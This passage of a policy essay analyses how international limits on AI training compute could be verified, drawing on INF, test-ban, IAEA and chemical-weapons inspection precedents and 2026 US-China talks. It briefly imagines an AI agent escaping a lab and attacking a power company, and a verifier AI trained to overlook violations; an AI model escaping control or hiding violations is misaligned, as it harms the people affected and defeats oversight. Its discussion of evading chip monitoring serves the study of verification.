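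People inside a hidden project can reveal what satellites cannot see, including its purpose. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent if 200 people know and 18 per cent if 20 do. Fear would lower both figures. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for years before a senior defector exposed it.

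The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected in chip-smuggling cases. It would also require officials to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The money might tempt someone at a trading company in Singapore, but an engineer at a secret site in a country that treats disclosure as treason would also need a safe way out for their family.

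### Which measurements would settle it

Optimists about verification can point to the small number of chip factories and how quickly new chips replace old ones. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock kept growing at that rate and inspectors tracked every new chip, untracked chips would make up half of the world's capacity after nine months and 16 per cent after two years. A hidden cluster would fall further behind the declared ones, and its chips would gradually fail.

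But the cluster would still perform as many operations as before, and better algorithms would let it do more with them. Its falling share of the world's computing is reassuring only if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else. If the danger comes from gaining a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, the hidden chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

China's own chip production is another reason for pessimism. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and noted that Huawei was building its own factories. A shortage of fast memory probably limits how many finished AI chips China can assemble from these wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect anyone to build a covert factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because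 one would be too large and complex. But even when other countries know where a factory is, they can't count the chips it makes if they aren't allowed inside.

An accurate comparison of the number of chips made with the number registered would help most to settle the dispute. If the gap were well below 80,000 chips, no state could break the cap within a year using hidden chips of the speed assumed here, no matter how well it hid them. Present estimates leave a gap of around a million chips. For China, the verifier would need figures for memory and packaging as well as wafers.

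Researchers could also measure how quickly the number of operations needed to reach a fixed set of abilities falls, and how much a training run slows when it is spread over many small sites. These figures would show how long a given cap remains enforceable.

Nobody has published a realistic test of how well analysts can find undeclared chips. A government could run one by hiding clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 chips on its own territory and asking analysts who don't know the locations to find them. The test would need many trials, because even ten successes in ten would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent. It would also have to include spread-out sites and old factories, since a state hiding chips would choose those.

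## Mutual inspection between the United States and China

A government can search for a rival's hidden data centres with its own satellites and spies, but it needs the rival's consent to look inside the ones it knows about. In *reciprocal verification*, two states give each other that consent on equal terms, with no agency overseeing them. Each side sends its own inspectors and draws its own conclusions. If either side finds a violation, it can protest, retaliate or leave the agreement.

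"Equal terms" could mean equal numbers of visits or equal chances of catching a violation, and the two differ when one side has more to inspect. IFP estimates that the United States has access to about ten times as much AI computing as China. Suppose the United States declares 200 data centres and China declares 20, each side may make 20 visits a year, and a visit always exposes any violation at the site. If each side hid one forbidden run at a declared site, American inspectors would be certain to find China's because they could visit every Chinese site. Chinese inspectors could visit only a tenth of the American sites, so they would have a 10 per cent chance of finding the American run. China would need 200 visits a year to have the same chance as the United States, and it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept that.

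### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The closest precedent for embedded evaluators from a rival state comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 1988 to 2001, each could have up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants.

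The Americans watched the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. The United States had no comparable plant, but to keep the terms equal it let the Soviets watch a factory at Magna, Utah, where the private company Hercules had made motors for the banned Pershing II.

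The inspectors worked at the gate and around the perimeter, and had no right to enter the production buildings. At Votkinsk they measured and weighed the vehicles that came out, and let through anything too small or light to carry a banned missile. When an SS-25 left, they could X-ray a limited part of its canister, and they could open as many as eight canisters a year. They could tell that the missile was not an SS-20 without learning how its guidance worked or what the factory was designing next.

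The two sides were still arguing about the instruments more than two years after signing the treaty. The X-ray machine was not ready until early 1990, and that March the Soviets sent missiles out unscanned because the two sides had not agreed on how to operate it. The American inspectors saw this, and the governments soon resolved the dispute.

Inspectors also had to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s at bases where the missiles carried warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that did this by measuring neutrons, with little disruption to the base. It worked because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one.

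Inspectors stationed permanently at one plant could not see what happened at another. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials dated the missile's first flight tests to the late 2000s. American inspectors were still stationed at Votkinsk then, under a later treaty, but a different company had developed the missile.

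### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tested their methods for verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on each other, before either had ratified it. The treaty, signed in 1974, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. American officials wanted to lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how large the explosion was. The Soviets preferred seismometers, which work from far away.

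The United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods in the *Joint Verification Experiment*. The United States set off a bomb in Nevada on 17 August, the Soviet Union set off one in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and scientists from each country measured both explosions. Each side could compare the methods and examine the other's equipment before any accusation depended on the results. The governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

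The cable could expose secrets, as AI inspections can. It was so close to the bomb that it could pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the weapon's design. The protocol therefore allowed the host to fit devices that blocked those signals and let through only what the other side needed to calculate the yield.

### When the evidence is the secret

Inspectors at Votkinsk could settle the question by measuring a missile's size, which was not what the Soviets most wanted to hide. Most of the rules proposed for AI laboratories have no such convenient measurement. To judge whether company A's latest reinforcement learning run broke a rule, a Chinese evaluator might have to read the code, the training tasks and the results. She would then know a good deal about how to repeat the run in China. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR, a US non-profit, so it is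 very unlikely to show it to a foreign government.

Models don't have to leave through a gate. A missile needs a railway wagon or a large lorry, but the weights of a frontier model fit on a few disks. Chips are more like missiles. Ten thousand of them, at 72 to a rack, would fill about 139 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count them going in and out, much as inspectors did with missiles at Votkinsk, without seeing any of the work inside.

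Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable measurements for predicting harm. They say interpretability cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept. This is a strong objection to a treaty that requires models to be aligned, but a weaker one to a cap on compute, because chips and electricity, like missiles, can be physically measured.

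Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison point out that governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are building AI. The Hercules plant at Magna shows that private ownership doesn't rule out foreign inspectors. But Hercules made missile motors for the government and had stopped making the banned ones, whereas inspections would expose the product that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

IFP describes a possible way around the problem. A trusted AI system would read the sensitive records, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped, so the host would lose almost no secrets. But both governments would have to trust the same AI, and each would suspect the other of having trained it to overlook something. Current AI systems also read records carelessly, as the Hugging Face investigators found. The idea seems better suited to narrow questions,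 where people can check a sample of the answers, than to deciding whether an entire laboratory has complied with an agreement.

### Three ways to exchange access

The two countries could exchange *resident evaluators*. Each could send 30 people, six to each of five companies, which is the number of inspectors that the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep at the other's missile plant under the INF Treaty. The evaluators could check compliance with rules whose breach would leave no trace in a data centre, such as Anthropic's 14-day ban on using a new model for research. Each country's intelligence service would presumably want its own officers among the 30, and the host would assume they were there. Engineers in Beijing or San Francisco would probably say much less to these evaluators than to METR. The exchange would therefore carry the greatest risk of espionage while giving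 the evaluators less access than some of them already have at home.

Under the second arrangement, each country's *national institute* would test its own companies' models using a shared protocol and exchange results with the other institute. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes, including China, work towards common guidelines and verification methods. Each side could give the other sealed questions on the day of the test, so that the other side could not train its model on the answers. But a company could still submit a weaker model.

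If both governments agreed to provide test results for every frontier model, China would probably learn more than the United States. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can already examine them, while the leading US companies mostly keep theirs secret.

*Data-centre inspection* would keep foreigners out of the laboratories. Inspectors would count chips and use the facility that both sides guard to check a sample of the declared work against the records. It is the best fit for a cap on compute, but the technology is only partly ready.

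| | Resident evaluators | National institutes | Data-centre inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can check** | Research practices, internal use of models, training records | Abilities and behaviour of the models submitted | Number of chips and the work declared for them |
| **Host reveals** | Methods, plans and the identities of key staff | Test results | Size of its sites and how it uses them |
| **Would miss** | Work done elsewhere and records withheld | Other models and the compute used | Gains from better methods; undeclared sites |
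| **Main obstacle** | Espionage | Trust in the other side's institute | Unfinished technology |

The institutes could begin with an experiment like the one in 1988. Both would run the same tests on one Chinese and one American model with public weights, then compare the scores. They could also use a small rack of chips, with one team running agreed jobs and the other trying to identify them from outside. These exercises would show whether the two sides get the same answer from the same evidence, without exposing a frontier model.

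### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The current talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and President Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

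At their Washington summit in September, the two leaders set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", a next round in November (the White House wrote "by November"), and the incident channel. The White House said that both sides had adopted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026), but the Chinese State Council's announcement still used "AI".

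Neither side has said much about how the channel will work. At talks before the summit, US officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

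Such a channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American power company, Beijing could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. The channel would provide no evidence, so Washington would have to decide whether to believe this. Some commentators compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed on that hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. A modest channel can therefore precede a limit, though the hotline did not make the treaty easier to verify.

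On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned against illusions about the two sides' differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans include no commitment to slow AI development. Exchanging methods also requires less of the national institutes than a shared protocol would, because neither side has to reveal its results.

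Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules.

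Bessent reported the meeting's most specific result the next day, telling CNBC the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

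A commitment to keep humans "involved" in military decisions would be hard to verify even with a written text. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved, and an outsider could tell this from a considered decision only by watching a military command at work, which neither side would allow.

As of early December, neither government has reported any terms that limit AI development or provide a way to verify such a limit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

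### Why neither government wants to slow down

American officials mainly say they fear losing to China. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen, he said that US laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

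The administration also objects to international control in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said the technology needed watching. The administration might accept reciprocal verification more easily than an international agency, because the United States would answer only to a treaty partner it had chosen.

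China's leaders have said less about a slowdown, and call for joint governance alongside continued development. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" so that AI would serve both prosperity and security (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes efforts to obstruct them. At the White House in September, Xi described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*.

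Chinese state media and commentators have been blunter. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and expected tighter US controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. They don't speak for the government, but anyone in Beijing who shares their view would see little reason to accept a limit just as China seemed to be catching up.

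If the United States would slow down but fears that China would cheat, good inspections might change its mind, but they could not settle which country should be ahead. An agreement under which both countries slowed by the same proportion would preserve the American lead, which Bessent wants and China has most reason to reject. An agreement that let China catch up first would instead give the United States reason to reject it. Negotiators would have to find a limit that both countries prefer to an open race, perhaps one on a narrow danger such as AI-assisted bioweapons, where being ahead matters less.

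### Building the tools before the agreement

Engineers can find out whether a limit could be verified before either government agrees to it. IFP argues that a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. With better verification tools, the two countries could restrict only the most dangerous work. Without them, IFP warns, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

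The research also takes time. Ansari estimates that secure counting of operations on chips is still years away, so a government that waited for a crisis would have to manage without it. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification.

IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would decide which facts about AI work it wants to verify and by when, then fund teams to build the tools and give them hardware for testing. A single rack can cost more than $3 million, and a good prototyping cluster tens of millions. Most non-profits can't afford that, but it is a small fraction of the $2.1 billion that C's hidden run at P would have cost.

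The most interesting proposal is a contest in which teams, which could include national AI institutes, would each receive a cluster of less than one megawatt, or up to about 700 chips at the 1.4 kW per chip assumed earlier. They would sign mock agreements about how to use the chips, then compete for prizes by breaking the agreements unnoticed or proving that another team had broken them. Most verification proposals have been tested mainly against their designers' own ideas of how someone might cheat, so the contest would produce evidence they lack. It would not show whether a method works on 100,000 chips or against an intelligence service. IFP therefore also wants a complete pilot data centre, with US intelligence agencies among those trying to defeat its checks.

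At the same time, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would build prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science. Intelligence agencies would learn to track foreign chips without anyone's cooperation. IFP cites Project Vela, which developed sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Vela began in 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

IFP would use the dialogue with China to discuss which technologies the two sides might accept, and whether they or a third party would carry out the checks. This seems compatible with Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices, and it requires neither side to promise a slowdown. Amodo, which makes verification hardware and so has a commercial interest in the idea, suggests starting with claims such as that a group of chips only runs finished models, or that the model in use is the one that passed certain tests.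 Its engineers say that companies and governments now need to tell them which claims matter most.

Critics can object that joint research on monitoring devices gives away secrets. Rivals won't trust a device they can't take apart, so they would have to share designs. Anyone who studies how to attack a monitor may also find flaws in the chips or networks around it, which a hostile state could use against real data centres. Teams that publish their failures help cheats as well as designers. Governments can limit these risks by using public models and small, isolated clusters, and by keeping the most sensitive attacks in national programmes. The 1988 experiment gave American and Soviet scientists much closer access to something more dangerous, each other's nuclear tests.

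The other objection is that talks give a rival time to catch up. IFP puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months. If the United States halved its pace while negotiating and China continued at full speed, the lead would be gone in 16 months. But verification research does not require a slower pace. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons while they compared verification instruments.

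Chinese officials could make the same complaint about Washington. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which it thinks might extend the American lead to more than two years. It argues that this would give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks. Beijing would see the United States discussing a future limit while trying to keep China far behind until it took effect. If the Chinese government believed this, it would have good reason to attend the meetings but withhold its best engineers.

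Governments can also use research as an excuse for delay. In the 1980s, some supporters of a full nuclear test ban thought seismometers were already good enough, and that the Reagan administration insisted on its cable partly to put off stricter limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force. Washington and Beijing could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how accurate a method has to be. If they agreed that measuring a data centre's utilisation to within one percentage point was enough, neither could keep asking for a better instrument once engineers had reached that accuracy.

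## An international inspection agency

If American inspectors report a forbidden training run at a Chinese data centre and Beijing denies it, other governments have only the two rivals' claims to judge by. An international agency's inspectors would answer to all its members, and every member would receive the same findings. China could still dispute the findings, but it would find it harder to dismiss them as American propaganda.

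Smaller states would gain the most from an agency. Malaysia hosts chips that Chinese companies rent, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, but neither is likely to win the right to send its own inspectors into American and Chinese data centres. If ten states inspected one another directly, they would need 90 inspection programmes, because each would inspect nine others, while an agency would need only ten, one for each state.

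An agency can also handle disputes by a fixed procedure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people, has drafted a treaty that includes one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Then, in a step that mutual inspection lacks, a council could ask for documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve an inspection.

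### Four separate jobs

Suppose the agency's inspectors calculate that company A used 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations on one training run, above the cap of 10²⁷. A replies that 2.5 × 10²⁶ of them repeated work it had lost when chips failed. Whoever *sets the rules* has to decide whether the cap counts repeated operations, and those who *inspect* have to check whether A did repeat that work. Somebody then has to *judge* whether A broke the agreement and, if it did, somebody has to *punish* it.

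The nuclear system divides these jobs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most states from building nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, employs the inspectors. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, decides whether a state has broken its inspection agreement and can report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

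By contrast, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues for one organisation that would make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce the results. This might be faster, but engineers would probably say less to an inspector who could cut off their country's chip supply, and a body that both wrote the rules and settled disputes about them could reinterpret them to reach the verdict it wanted. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

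### How the IAEA counts plutonium

IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. The operator of a plant draws up a balance for a fixed period, and the inspectors check it by weighing and sampling:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Even when no material has been diverted, a plant's balance rarely comes to exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The agency checks whether the discrepancy could hide a *significant quantity*, roughly enough for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg a year and its balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg. For inspectors to detect a diversion 95 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg, which is enough for about 33 bombs.

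In 2003 Japan disclosed that its plant at Tokai had 206 kg less plutonium than expected from its accounts, a gap that had grown over 25 years. Few people suspected Japan of building bombs, but the accounts alone could not rule it out. The agency therefore also relies on seals and surveillance. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's count of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

A compute account has the same weakness. If the inspectors' estimate of utilisation has a standard error of three percentage points, they can reliably detect a discrepancy across A's 300,000 chips in a year only if it is at least about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, almost a full run at the cap. With a standard error of one point, they could detect a discrepancy as small as 3.1 × 10²⁶.

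The IAEA also sets *timeliness goals* for detecting a diversion. They are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb. An AI agency could set a similar goal for detecting a training run in progress. With all its chips, A needs 96 days to reach the cap, so monthly accounts would leave about two months to respond. But nobody knows how long a state would need to turn the finished model into a decisive advantage.

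*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" may copy the IAEA's institutional form without the physical measurements that make the IAEA work. This objection, like a similar one from Fujimoto and Benz, matters much less for a cap on compute than for rules about a model's alignment.

### Iraq's other buildings

Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq later admitted that in 1990 it had also begun a crash effort to make a bomb from the declared fuel, hoping to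 finish before the inspectors could stop it.

The agency already had the power to call a *special inspection* when the information it had was not enough to do its job, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains. But it had no satellites or spies of its own to help it decide where to look. After Iraq, member states began to share more intelligence, which led the agency to request a special inspection of two sites in North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused. The Security Council urged it to comply but imposed no penalty, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

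The main reform was the *Additional Protocol* of 1997. States that accept it also declare their uranium mines, nuclear research and factories for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In 2003 such samples revealed enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had refurbished the workshop before allowing the sampling. An AI agency could not rely on similar traces, because once an operator has wiped a chip, nobody can tell from the chip what it was used to train. The agency would need records that operators commit to in advance.

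According to Scher and colleagues, 144 states had accepted the protocol by June 2025. But it is voluntary, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the most worrying states can decline the most intrusive inspections. An AI treaty should make accepting such inspections a condition of membership from the start.

### Syria's reactor

Better access helps only if governments act on what inspectors find. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused to let them return. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

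The Board voted by 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and each could also veto any action by the Council, which discussed the case that July and did nothing. The inspectors had done their job with very little access, and the Board had ruled against Syria, but no punishment followed.

Critics of an IAEA for AI sometimes call the existing IAEA a failure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) responds that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on standards and monitoring compliance. That seems right, but the Syrian case supports the critics on enforcement.

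### Managed access and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

The convention also protects industrial secrets through *managed access*. A host can cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. Brazil negotiated a similar arrangement with the IAEA in 2004. It had put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant to protect their design. After months of argument, the inspectors accepted a partial view and checked the uranium going in and coming out. An AI company could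 likewise hide its model's architecture while inspectors checked hashes, chip records and power use.

Any member may also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state. The host gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It cannot refuse the inspection, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it. But the host may take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it into the site. A company could end a training run and wipe its chips in that time, so an AI treaty would also have to treat missing records as a violation.

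In the almost thirty years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state has requested a challenge inspection. A state that accuses a rival and finds nothing looks foolish and may invite an accusation in return, so governments have preferred to raise suspicions in private. The threat of an inspection might still have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure how many. Domestic laws also weaken that threat. The US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An agency that chose some sites at random would avoid much of the embarrassment, because a visit would not imply an accusation.

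### Five designs for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, with a mandate to spread the benefits of AI and check that development is safe. It would monitor companies and data centres. A parallel Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that failed the agency's checks.

The MIRI draft is stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. A developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10²² operations. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms.

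Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries for their oversight of civilian AI. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the organisation would help countries meet the standards. The proposal's models include the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), such bodies monitor whether countries adopt good regulations, and in some cases whether they enforce them.

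A network of national AI institutes, which first met in November 2024, already shares methods and tests models together. Before that meeting, the British and American institutes had agreed to exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Belfield sees the network as the starting point for the agency he proposes.

The fifth design would move the most dangerous work into a joint project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes giving a single secure institution the sole right to train models using more than a set amount of computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports proposed limits of 10²³ operations for one such laboratory and 10²⁴ for MAGIC.

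| | Belfield's agency | MIRI draft | Country certification | Institute network | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Probably US allies, without China | Open to all; the United States and China govern | States that seek a certificate | Governments with AI institutes, mostly US allies | Participating governments |
| **Threshold** | About 10²⁶ operations at first | Approval above 10²²; ban above 10²⁴ | Set by common standards | None | 10²³ or 10²⁴ |
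| **Inspection** | Remote checks, later audits of the largest data centres | Inspectors on site; up to 20 challenge inspections per state a year | Review of each country's regulation | Tests that companies allow | Search for forbidden training elsewhere |
| **Voting** | Not specified | Each council member has a veto | By consensus in the FATF | None | One vote per state at CERN, the physics laboratory often used as a model |
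| **Response to a violation** | Stop supplying advanced chips | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or force | Loss of certificate and trade | None | Ban on outside training, which states would enforce |
| **Non-members** | No large purchases of advanced chips | No chips or chipmaking equipment; force if they pursue superintelligence | Trade restrictions | Unaffected | Same ban as members |

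Belfield's threshold is a hundred times higher than the one in the MIRI ban, so his agency could concentrate on perhaps five to ten companies. The MIRI agency would have to find clusters as small as 17 chips, which cost little more than $500,000 and fit in an ordinary office. Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below about 100 chips. They set their limits so low, and restrict research as well, partly because they estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before.

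The MIRI draft's voting rules are also a serious weakness. Its council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the OPCW's rule, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's own intelligence and its freedom to act alone, so the two powers are back to mutual inspection whenever they disagree.

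Certification requires less of states and has worked elsewhere without force. Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an International Monetary Fund working paper that a country's capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP after the FATF put it on its "grey list". But a certificate shows only that a country regulates its companies properly, and the danger may be a secret government project. Trager and colleagues confined their proposal to civilian AI, so it would not cover military laboratories.

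A joint project would simplify inspection, since any large training run elsewhere would be illegal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that such a project could have more legitimacy than a company's or a single nation's. In 1946, the United States similarly proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, under which it would have had to accept inspections before the United States gave up its bombs and could not have vetoed punishments. China might see a joint AI project dominated by American companies much as the Soviet Union saw that plan.

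States could also combine these designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggests that several overlapping institutions may emerge instead of one agency. For example, the institutes could test models, an inspectorate could count chips, and a separate council could judge violations.

### After a proven violation

Suppose the council finds that A's run broke the cap. A fine would leave A with the forbidden model. Inspectors could watch A delete the weights, but they could not prove that no copy existed. A more reliable remedy would be to cut A's allowance for the next year and let its rivals exceed the cap by the same amount. That would remove much of A's advantage, though it would also permit more of the training the agreement was meant to limit.

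If a government had organised the violation, the council would need to apply more pressure. Belfield proposes stopping deliveries of new chips until the state complies. If the state's computing would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, a year without deliveries would leave it with 40 per cent of what it expected. In the deterrence condition, this increases the loss from being caught. The threat is much weaker against China, which makes its own chips.

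Scher and colleagues would allow cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence, and other parties would agree not to retaliate. They argue that spelling this out strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to recognise. But a nuclear-armed state is unlikely to accept another's bombing of its territory just because it signed an agreement allowing it. The draft also lets a party strike on "credible evidence" before the council has reviewed the case, so a mistaken accusation could start a war.

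Negotiators can limit vetoes. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN team that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The next year, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to give that job to the convention's own agency, the OPCW. After the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, the members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild punishment that Russia could not prevent.

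Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of UN sanctions. If a party formally complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany used this *snapback* in 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Under an AI treaty, chip deliveries could similarly stop automatically unless the council voted to continue them. Only a finding by the inspectorate should start this process, so that one government cannot cut off another with a false accusation.

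### From company evaluators to international inspectors

An agency would need people who can read training logs and recognise an unusual chip schedule. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic are already learning to do this. The MIRI draft provides for American and Chinese "embedded auditors", including former AI developers, at selected organisations. Four changes would turn company evaluators into inspectors whose findings a foreign government might believe.

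The first is *accreditation*. The agency would test applicants, check their finances and assign them to laboratories, so Anthropic would no longer choose who examined it. It would pay them from members' contributions. An evaluator from METR could apply like anyone else.

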